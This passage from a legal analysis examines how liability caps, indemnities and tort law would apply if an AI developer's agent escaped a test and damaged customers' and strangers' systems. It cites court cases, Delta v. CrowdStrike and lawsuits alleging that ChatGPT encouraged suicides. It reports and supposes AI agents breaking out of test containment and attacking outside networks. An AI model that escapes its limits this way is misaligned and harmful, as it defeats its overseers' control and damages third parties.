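This argument is considerably stronger against OpenAI because its cap limits each party's total liability "under the Agreement", and a tort claim for wrecking someone's computers does not obviously arise under an agreement to supply a model. Anthropic's limits apply to damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, whether the claim is in contract or tort. Anthropic would still have to show some connection between those terms and an accident in its own laboratory. The connection would be fairly clear if the agent reached the customer through access that the customer had given the service.

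OpenAI's arbitration clause is broader than its cap because it covers any claim relating to the agreement "or the Services". The customer might therefore have to arbitrate its uncapped tort claim.

Arbitration would affect the outcome because a single arbitrator would decide whether the developer had been grossly negligent, a question that American courts often leave to a jury. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds. Both companies' business terms also rule out class actions. OpenAI groups similar claims into batches of up to 50 when the same or similar lawyers bring 25 or more within ninety days. An accident that harmed 10,000 customers would therefore lead to at least 200 proceedings, and different arbitrators could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

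### What the indemnities cover

Suppose a haulage company uses a developer's model to run an agent that books deliveries, and the agent deletes a supplier's records. The supplier sues the haulage company for $50 million. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise to indemnify their business customers, so the haulage company might expect the developer to cover the claim.

But those promises cover only claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. Neither company promises to pay if an agent injures someone, destroys data or empties a bank account. The additional indemnities in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are also limited to intellectual property. The haulage company would have to pay the supplier and then claim the money from the developer as damages, subject to the cap.

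Customers give OpenAI a broader indemnity than it gives them. If the supplier sued OpenAI instead, OpenAI could ask the haulage company to pay, because customers must indemnify it against any claim related to the applications they build. The indemnity also covers claims related to customers' content or to use of the service in breach of the agreement. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the haulage company could owe the full $50 million, while OpenAI's liability to the haulage company would stay limited to a year's fees.

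OpenAI's indemnity can apply even if the customer did nothing wrong, because a claim over damage caused by a flaw in the model would still be "related to" the customer's application. But California courts tend to read a general indemnity narrowly when a company uses it to recover the cost of its own active negligence, so OpenAI might not succeed.

Anthropic asks its business customers for a narrower indemnity. They must cover claims related to the data they provide or to use that breaks its policies, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. Because agents act on what customers give them, Anthropic could still argue that "inputs" covers many claims. Its consumer terms are broader, requiring individuals to indemnify it for claims related to their use of the service. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations.

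OpenAI has also made users responsible for the actions that "dots", its name for a type of autonomous agent, take on their behalf. Users must set limits for these agents and supervise them. According to ConductAtlas's change log, OpenAI added this section around 30 September 2026. Holding users responsible is reasonable for a purchase that they asked for and could have checked. The section does not help OpenAI with an agent that escapes from one of OpenAI's own tests, because that agent is not acting on any customer's behalf.

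### California: wilful harm, broken laws and gross negligence

Section 1668 of the California Civil Code, which dates from 1872, invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury to a person or property, or a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". It does not mention caps, so companies argued that they could limit damages for deliberate wrongs as long as they did not exclude them completely.

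The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). VanLaw manufactured a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England alleged that it lost the account because VanLaw had offered to supply Trader Joe's directly with a copy of the sauce. Their contract excluded damages for lost profits, which were New England's main loss. The court held that section 1668 prevents a party from limiting damages for wilful injury as well as from excluding them.

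The court left most caps enforceable. Parties may still limit what they owe for breaking a contract, unless the breach also violates a duty that exists independently of the contract and falls within section 1668. A developer could probably rely on its cap if it deliberately cut off a customer to serve a more profitable one, but it could not if its staff deliberately sabotaged the customer's computers.

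Harm caused by an escaped agent is hard to classify as wilful injury. The agent may have pursued a plan to break into the customer's systems, but it has no legal personality, and none of the developer's employees wanted the break-in. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not treat the system's plan as the company's intention.

The words "violation of law" may help the customer more, because they include negligent violations. If the developer broke a safety statute and the violation led to the escape, the customer could argue that the cap exempts the developer from responsibility for breaking the law. The developer would reply that a statute such as SB 53 creates duties to the state, which only the Attorney General can enforce, through penalties that the cap does not reduce. Much would depend on whether the customer could base its own claim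 on the statute.

In cases of ordinary negligence, courts will usually hold a business customer to the cap. The main exception comes from *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required from a patient. The court reasoned that the public needed the hospital's services and that patients could not bargain over the terms. A company that can choose between several developers has a much weaker case than that patient, although its case could be stronger if one model became essential to running a power grid or a hospital.

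Gross negligence is the most likely ground for defeating a cap after an AI accident, but section 1668 does not mention it. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that an agreement releasing liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable as a matter of public policy. It described gross negligence as a lack of even "scant care", or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do.

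A developer would argue that a cap accepted by a company differs from a release signed by a parent, because a cap leaves something to recover. The *New England* decision weakens this argument, because the court refused to distinguish between limiting and excluding damages for wilful injury. In practice, a cap that leaves a customer with less than one per cent of its loss is close to a release. A court or an arbitrator could well extend the rule to caps, but Anthropic's customers could not count on it.

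The table shows what the customer could recover under California law, assuming its claim falls within the contract's limits and the developer can pay.

| What the customer proves | OpenAI's agreement | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract or ordinary negligence | $2 million | $2 million |
| Gross negligence | $300 million, because the contract lifts both limits | $300 million if the rule on releases also covers caps, otherwise $2 million |
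| Wilful injury | $300 million | $300 million, under section 1668 |

The difference between $2 million and $300 million depends largely on the meaning of "gross negligence", which OpenAI's agreement does not define. In California, taking some precautions is often enough to defeat the allegation, because it shows at least scant care. A developer that had isolated its test environment and monitored the agent but misjudged its abilities would have a good defence. Its defence would be weaker if, like OpenAI in July 2026, it had seen agents break out of their limits and then resumed testing. Even then, it could point to the repairs it made before resuming. The customer would have to show that the repairs were so inadequate, given what the developer knew, that resuming was an extreme departure from reasonable practice.

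European customers may have an easier test to meet than showing a lack of even scant care, because Irish law governs their contracts. In *ICDL v ECDL Foundation*, a dispute over computer-skills licences that reached the Irish Supreme Court in 2012, the courts treated gross negligence as a failure to meet the required standard by "a significant margin".

### New York: recklessness and nominal sums

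New York is stricter about what counts as gross negligence. The leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), followed a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. A dispatcher at the company that monitored the building's fire alarm misunderstood a call from the building and then ignored its alarm signals. The contract limited the company's liability, but the New York Court of Appeals held that a company cannot use such a clause to avoid damages for gross negligence. The court defined gross negligence as conduct that shows reckless disregard for others' rights or "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing, and it let that allegation go to trial.

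The decision covers clauses that exclude liability or limit it to a nominal sum. In 2020, in litigation over mortgage-backed securities, the same court confirmed that in claims for breach of contract the rule covers only those clauses. The customer in the example would therefore have to argue that $2 million is nominal, which would be much harder than arguing that a $100 cap is. The sum is large by most standards, but it is less than 1% of $300 million. The developer would say that a year's fees are a real remedy that the parties agreed on.

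Large customers that negotiate their own agreements often choose New York law, although it does not govern OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard contracts. These customers would be wise to write in an exception for gross negligence instead of relying on *Sommer*.

### Britain and the European Union

In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 restricts liability limits even for ordinary negligence. A business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and a limit on liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable. Limits on liability for breach of contract must also be reasonable when one business deals on the other's standard terms. To decide whether a cap expressed as a sum of money is reasonable, the court considers what resources the company could expect to have available and how far it could have insured itself.

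Two software cases show how much the enforceability of a liability cap can depend on the parties. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, a software error overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. In 1994 the High Court found the contract's £100,000 cap on damages unreasonable, partly because the supplier was much larger than the council and had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed software system, and the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the contract price. The companies had negotiated with roughly equal bargaining power, and the judges thought the companies were better placed than a court to decide what was fair.

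The developer in the example would be closer to the supplier in *St Albans*, because it has $500 million of insurance, 250 times the cap, and wrote the contract itself. But a British customer of OpenAI or Anthropic probably couldn't use this argument, because its contract is under Irish law, which has no equally broad test of reasonableness for caps between businesses. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law in such a contract only if a party imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. Both developers apply Irish law to customers throughout the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so they can argue that they wanted one law for the region. Anthropic can add that its British customers contract with its Irish company, whereas OpenAI's British customers contract with an American company. The Act is more likely to protect someone who buys from a British company that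 has built its own product on the model.

Consumers in the European Union have stronger protection. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that a business did not negotiate individually does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the business and the consumer. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury. Choosing the law of a country outside the EU does not remove this protection if the contract is closely connected with a member state. A European court would be very unlikely to enforce a $100 limit on compensation for an injury, and EU product liability law separately prevents producers from contracting out of their liability under that law. OpenAI uses different consumer terms in Europe.

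### Delta v. CrowdStrike

No court has yet applied these rules to a catastrophe caused by an AI system. The closest comparison is the defective Falcon software update that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers on 19 July 2024. It crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million.

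CrowdStrike's lawyers say its contract with Delta limits damages to the single-digit millions of dollars. Even at the top of that range, Delta would recover less than two per cent of its claimed loss. To recover more, Delta has to show that the cap does not apply, which explains much of how it has argued its case.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, mainly for gross negligence. Delta says CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing and sent it to every customer at once instead of in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. A staged release would have shown the fault on a few machines first.

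On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove this allegation. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* argued that the judge had removed the most serious claims and that the contract would probably cap any damages. Both reported that the gross negligence claim survived.

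The ruling does not mean that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because at this stage a Georgia court can dismiss a case only if it is certain that the claimant could not win. Delta still has to prove gross negligence and answer the argument that it made its own losses worse. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated computer systems and its refusal of their help.

Shareholders who made similar complaints about testing have done worse. They alleged that CrowdStrike had no quality assurance team and put speed before everything else. In January 2026 Judge Robert Pitman, of the federal court in Austin, dismissed their lawsuit because they had not plausibly shown an intention to defraud, but allowed them to try again. Gross negligence is therefore an attractive claim for a customer trying to defeat a cap, because evidence of careless testing can support it without proof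 that anyone meant to deceive.

Delta's suit was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. A final judgment would be the best available evidence of how an American court treats a cap after a mass software failure, though the parties may settle first.

An AI developer's customers would have some advantages over Delta. Delta is also suing for computer trespass, on the basis that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike can reply that a customer that buys security software expects updates. A developer whose agent broke into a customer's network could not make that argument, and would have to argue instead that nobody at the company meant the agent to enter the network.

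The customers would also find it much harder than Delta to prove an extreme departure from normal practice. Delta could point to a staged release, an ordinary precaution that software companies know how to take, but there is much less agreement about how to contain an agent that is trying to escape. Proving such a departure should become easier as incidents accumulate and developers adopt the same safeguards.

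### Whether businesses should be free to agree on caps

Suppose a developer's model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a particular customer a $300 million loss. Without a cap, that risk costs the developer an average of $300,000 a year, or 15 per cent of the customer's $2 million fee. If the chance is one in a hundred, the average cost is $3 million, which is more than the fee. The developer would have to charge far more or refuse the customer. Customers with little at stake would also pay to protect customers with a great deal at stake.

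One argument for liability caps is that they leave the risk with the customer, who usually knows better than the developer what a failure would cost. A supplier of AI models cannot easily tell whether an account belongs to a design studio or to a company that routes ambulances. The customer can also keep a backup, limit what the model can access, or buy insurance for the amount it needs.

Caps also appeal to insurers, who have difficulty covering many losses at once. One flaw in a popular model can harm thousands of customers on the same day, as the CrowdStrike update did. If 1,000 customers like the one in the example all suffered the same loss, the developer would owe $300 billion without caps and $2 billion with them, and an insurer could at least consider covering the smaller amount.

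This argument is weaker than it looks, because capping the developer's liability leaves the other $298 billion of losses with the customers, whose insurers then face the same simultaneous claims. Customers may also have to dispute their insurers' refusals to pay. United Airlines' insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because others had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

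The argument from informed consent depends on who the customer is. A bank with its own lawyers can read and negotiate a cap, but a small business that clicks to accept the standard terms can do neither, and will find a similar cap at the next supplier. OpenAI offers the American government better terms. For federal buyers, the cap does not apply to fraud or to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, and the customer does not have to indemnify OpenAI. Bargaining power is not the whole explanation, because federal law restricts open-ended indemnities by agencies, but the changes show that OpenAI can do business on other terms.

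The strongest objection to liability caps is that they weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm. A developer that will never owe a customer more than a year's fees gains little from spending money to prevent the customer's larger losses, except to protect its reputation. The cap also doesn't vary with the danger, so the same $2 million limit applies whether the model drafts newsletters or controls a chemical plant. An exception for gross negligence restores some incentive, but only to avoid extreme carelessness, since a developer could be moderately careless every day and keep its cap.

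Whether a liability cap seems fair therefore depends largely on which side can prevent the loss. When a model writes a faulty report, the customer can check it before using it, so a low cap seems fair. The usual reasons for putting the risk on the customer hardly apply when an agent escapes from the developer's own test, even though the contract may set the same cap.

Large commercial contracts often deal with this by setting a second, higher cap for particular risks, such as a leak of personal data. A developer could accept such a cap, set at the amount of its insurance, for damage its own systems do outside the service. With $500 million of cover, the developer in the example could pay this customer in full but not 1,000 customers in the same position, so the contract would also need a total limit for each incident and a rule for sharing the money.

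## What developers owe people who have no contract with them

The developer's contracts do not limit what the families of the 200 dead in the example can claim in tort. Under American law, the families could sue for negligence, product liability, or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, explains to developers and policymakers how tort law bears on mass harm caused by AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who co-wrote the primer, concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

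| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage | Showing what a careful developer would have done differently |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The developer must have supplied the model commercially |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity qualifies, and its particular danger caused the harm | Persuading a court to extend the doctrine to AI |

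The choice-of-law clauses in the developer's contracts do not bind strangers either. An American court hearing a stranger's claim will usually apply the law of the state most closely connected with the injury, so an accident with victims in every state could involve fifty versions of tort law.

### Negligence

According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an AI developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage. It applies to developing and storing a system as well as releasing it, so a developer can breach it through careless testing.

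Breach is harder to prove. Judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

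Suppose the developer could have spent $40 million to cut its test off from the internet completely, reducing the chance of an escape from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With $60 billion at stake, the precaution would have prevented an average loss of $54 million, so leaving it out was careless. But if it would have reduced the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would have prevented an average loss of only $5.4 million, and the developer could reasonably have decided not to spend the money. Nobody can measure these probabilities with much confidence, and each side would find an expert to defend a figure that helped its case.

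The developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan expects that victims will often find enough of it, because a model's outrageous behavior suggests that someone at the company was careless. He worries that the search will cost so much that some victims will settle cheaply or never sue. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, courts should let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts already allow this for some accidents, as English judges did in 1863 for a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse.

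A developer would answer that barrels rarely fall out of carefully run warehouses, whereas an agent might escape from even a carefully run test. That is a respectable defence to negligence, but it could expose the developer to strict liability, because an activity that stays hazardous however careful people are is close to the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity.

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability for negligence can also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to do both. For example, a record of a near miss may help engineers prevent another, but it also helps a claimant prove that the company knew about the risk.

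### Product liability and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, and people who never bought the product can usually sue. Courts tend to find a design defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

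It is unclear whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Courts have long treated cars and water heaters as products, but they generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images that way.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies ran an app on which users messaged chatbots that imitated fictional people. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his ordinary life, and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after messaging that character. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

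In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about what the chatbots wrote, but also that the app did not check users' ages, lacked a way for them to report problems, and gave chatbots human mannerisms such as stuttering.

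The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with the boy and so owed him no duty of care. Conway applied a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. This reasoning would help strangers in Florida, because it doesn't depend on whether the victim was a user.

The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Other courts will face the same question. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense.

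The claim against Google matters to any developer whose models other companies build into their products. Loughran and Jones's *Artificial intelligence on trial* explains that the court allowed Garcia to sue Google as a component maker, largely because she alleged that the underlying language model made the app defective. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

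Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Ramakrishnan cites. The decision is therefore one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law on unproven facts, and state courts can disagree with it.

Even if every state followed *Garcia*, product liability would probably not help the victims in the example. Ramakrishnan points out that it covers commercial sale or distribution, so it does not apply to a model that a company uses internally, and often does not apply to a stolen one. The developer in the example had not supplied the escaped agent to anyone. Product liability fits better when a customer uses an agent it bought, as the haulage company did when its agent deleted a supplier's records. That supplier could argue that the agent was a defective product that harmed a bystander,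 but it would have to show that losing the records was more than a financial loss.

Another article in Lawfare argues that AI's capacity to cause harm on a massive scale is itself a reason to classify it as a product. This might persuade a court undecided about whether software is a product, but it doesn't resolve the problem of a model that nobody has sold.

### Suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces most of the important suits that have followed. Ramakrishnan lists those filed by early 2026, and IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more. Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) covers the latest step in the Florida State University litigation.

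| Suit | What the claimants allege | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | Filed in a California state court, August 2025 |
| Seven suits by users and families | ChatGPT contributed to suicides or serious psychological harm | Filed in California state courts, November 2025 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT endorsed a man's delusions about his mother, and he killed her | Filed in a California state court, December 2025 |
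| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack of April 2025 | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims, November 2026 |
| Habib, Hill and Works suits | ChatGPT led a 15-year-old to suicide and caused psychosis in two adults | Filed in San Francisco, October 2026 |

Most of these claimants used ChatGPT themselves or lost a relative who did. The mother in the *First County Bank* case and the people shot at Florida State University are closer to the strangers in the example, because someone else's conversations with ChatGPT allegedly put them in danger. But every suit in the table concerns what a chatbot wrote to a person, so none would settle what a developer owes when its agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

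State governments are suing OpenAI as well. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued it on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. Florida sued in June and later asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. These suits could change how OpenAI behaves, but a victim who wants compensation will usually have to bring their own claim.

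### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

If rubble from someone's dynamite hits you, you can recover damages without proving that they were careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes abnormally dangerous activities as uncommon ones that can create large risks even when done carefully. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that AI belongs in this category because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

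Porcaro (2026) revived the argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. "Ultrahazardous" is an older name for the same doctrine. He argued that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that developers' own descriptions of their models support this. He expected someone to try the argument in court soon.

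Many American courts would begin with the six factors in the Second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law. Porcaro does not go through them, but his argument is stronger on some than on others.

| Factor | For treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Agents have already broken into outside systems | The break-ins that Porcaro describes took little of value |
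| The harm is likely to be great | One agent can attack many systems, including hospitals and power grids | Most uses of AI could not cause a disaster |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Developers admit that their safeguards are imperfect | Stricter isolation might prevent most escapes |
| The activity is not in common use | Few companies can train or test the most capable models | Hundreds of millions of people use AI |
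| The place is inappropriate | A test with a route to the internet can reach anyone | A developer's own data centre is the natural place for a test |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Outsiders gain little from a test that escapes | Tests reveal dangerous abilities before release |

Porcaro's point about reasonable care has support from people who oppose heavy liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect some developers from claims over customers' misuse, yet Ball thinks the problems of understanding and controlling AI will probably "never" have a perfect solution. Porcaro's main example helps him less, because he stresses that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the break-in, OpenAI may have been careless, which ordinary negligence already covers.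 To succeed under the stricter doctrine, he needs an accident that could have happened to a careful developer.

Common use is the most serious difficulty. The Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduced the test to two requirements: the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Ramakrishnan stresses that under this version, common use rules out the claim however dangerous the activity is. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build powerful models.

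Much depends on how a court describes the activity. Using AI is as common as driving, but very few companies run hundreds of autonomous agents to exploit software flaws with the agents' usual safeguards removed. Courts make similar distinctions elsewhere, such as between handling chemicals, which many people do, and manufacturing explosives, which few do. A claimant should therefore describe what the developer was doing on the day of the accident, while the developer will prefer to talk about its industry.

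The example avoids another obstacle that Ramakrishnan identifies, which is that courts have generally refused to apply this doctrine to companies that merely sell dangerous things. A gun shop is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how buyers use the guns. A developer could make the same argument about a model it had sold, but not about the agent in the example, which it was using itself in its own laboratory.

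Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability on policy grounds. Medical advice from a chatbot may save many people who pay the developer little or nothing for it. A developer that had to pay for every harmful answer, including reasonable ones, might make its chatbot refuse too many useful questions. This is a good reason not to impose strict liability on everything a model does, but a weaker reason to exempt a hazardous internal test.

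The argument for strict liability is therefore plausible for hazardous tests but much weaker for AI in general. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data.

### Acts of God

Tort law has its own version of force majeure. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless, because anyone who brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped was liable when it did. Mr Justice Blackburn, who had stated this rule in the lower court, suggested a possible exception for an act of God or *vis major* (overwhelming force).

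*Nichols v. Marsland* (1876) turned that suggestion into a defence. A landowner had dammed a stream to make ornamental lakes. Rain heavier than any witness could remember burst the banks, and the water swept away four county bridges. The jury found that she had not been careless and could not reasonably have anticipated such a flood, and the Court of Appeal held that she was not liable.

An act of God has to be a natural event, so an agent's escape would not qualify by itself. A developer could use the defence only if something like an earthquake had broken the barriers around its test, and it would have to explain why it had not designed them to survive one. English judges later became less willing to accept the defence, and in 1917 the House of Lords cast doubt on *Nichols* when it held a town liable for flooding after exceptional rain. In the United States, the Second Restatement applies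 strict liability even where an unexpected force of nature contributed to the harm, though not every court has followed it.

*Rylands* itself would be of little help to the bereaved families. The House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that the rule protects interests in land, so it can't support a claim for death or injury.

### When a criminal misuses the model

A developer has a better defence if a criminal used its model to cause the harm. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between an earlier careless act and the injury. They usually do not do so when the defendant should have guarded against that crime. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room would probably still be liable if the stranger stole the guest's belongings.

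In the Florida State University shooting cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that, in motions to dismiss three suits, the company also argued that it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT was not a product.

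The argument about factual information is attractive because the same facts may be in a library. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay simply because it released a model that teaches well. Courts have protected ordinary sellers in much the same way. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to find out whether their customers hold driving licences.

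But Ramakrishnan argues that developers should sometimes be liable for misuse. Developers have publicly promised to reduce the risk of severe misuse, which makes it difficult to call every such crime unforeseeable. A developer that knew about a particular user would have an even weaker case. Engadget cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI flagged the account of the suspect in a Canadian mass shooting months before the attack but did not tell the police. If a court accepted those facts, OpenAI could not easily claim that it knew nothing, but the claimant would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to act and that a warning would have prevented the deaths.

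The developer in the example has no criminal to blame. It might say that the agent's own decision to attack broke the chain of causation, but California's AB 316 prevents it from relying on the system's autonomy. The causation defence would be more realistic if a thief had stolen the model and released it, though the victims would then reply that good security is meant to prevent such thefts.

### Purely financial loss

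When the claimant has no contract with the developer, the economic loss rule usually bars a negligence claim unless the claimant was injured or their own property was damaged. In the example, this rule would reduce the damages people could recover by more than any dispute over fault would.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a large industrial accident in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles lasted almost four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses sued over lost customers. The court unanimously rejected their claims for purely financial loss, even though the losses were real and the leak had plainly contributed to them. It could find no sensible way to limit who could claim. If a restaurant near the leak could claim, its suppliers might also claim, and then their own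 suppliers.

The same rule would treat businesses differently even if an escaped agent affected them in similar ways. A factory whose machines the agent ruined could claim for the machines and for profits lost while it replaced them. Another factory that closed because the first one stopped supplying it would normally get nothing. Deleted files are harder to classify because courts disagree on whether data counts as property. Ramakrishnan notes that the rule could even complicate a claim for money that a hacker takes from a bank account.

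Ramakrishnan considers some of these results unacceptable. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer. An AI model cannot be held liable as a human fraudster would be, and the developer generally has no duty to prevent purely financial loss, so nobody compensates the consumer. He calls this a "remedial black-hole problem". He wants courts to require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them.

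Under his proposal, the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. The proposal would do much more for a business whose accounts an agent had emptied than for one that lost trade because of damage elsewhere. It is not current law, and it deals with released models, so a court would have to extend it to cover a model that escaped from a test.

### The three claims in the example

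Suppose the agent disabled hospitals, factories and an ambulance dispatch system, and the $60 billion in losses consists of:

- $1 billion for the 200 deaths;
- $19 billion for damaged systems and the profits lost as a result;
- $40 billion lost by businesses whose own systems kept working but whose banks, suppliers or customers had stopped.

| Victims | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
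|---|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | Possible, if they prove breach and causation | Unlikely, because the developer had not supplied the agent | Possible, if a court accepts the argument |
| Owners of damaged systems | Possible, if they prove breach | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possible, if the court also treats the damage as physical |
| Businesses that only lost trade | Usually nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |

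The financial-loss rule would remove two-thirds of the total before anyone examined how careful the developer had been. The businesses that lost $40 billion would have to claim on their own insurance or persuade a court to make an exception.

The owners of damaged systems would find breach of duty the hardest thing to prove. They would need the developer's logs, its internal warnings and an expert who could say which safeguard was missing and what it would have cost. They might also have to find out whose agent caused the damage. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and a less well-equipped victim could take much longer to identify the source.

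The families would have to prove breach too, but causation could be harder because they would have to prove it separately for each death. Suppose a man had a stroke and waited an hour for an ambulance because the dispatch system had failed. If prompt treatment would have saved only 40 per cent of patients like him, his family could not show that he would probably have survived. Some states allow damages for the lost chance of survival, but in others the family would recover nothing.

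Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care, but they would still have to prove what caused each death. A judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so one favourable ruling could help thousands of victims in the same state. The developer's best defence against a negligence claim is that nobody could have made the test safe, but victims could use that argument as evidence that the test was abnormally dangerous.

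## Statutes that widen or narrow developers' liability

American courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product, but the European Union has answered the question through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and defines products to include software. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

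### How the EU directive works

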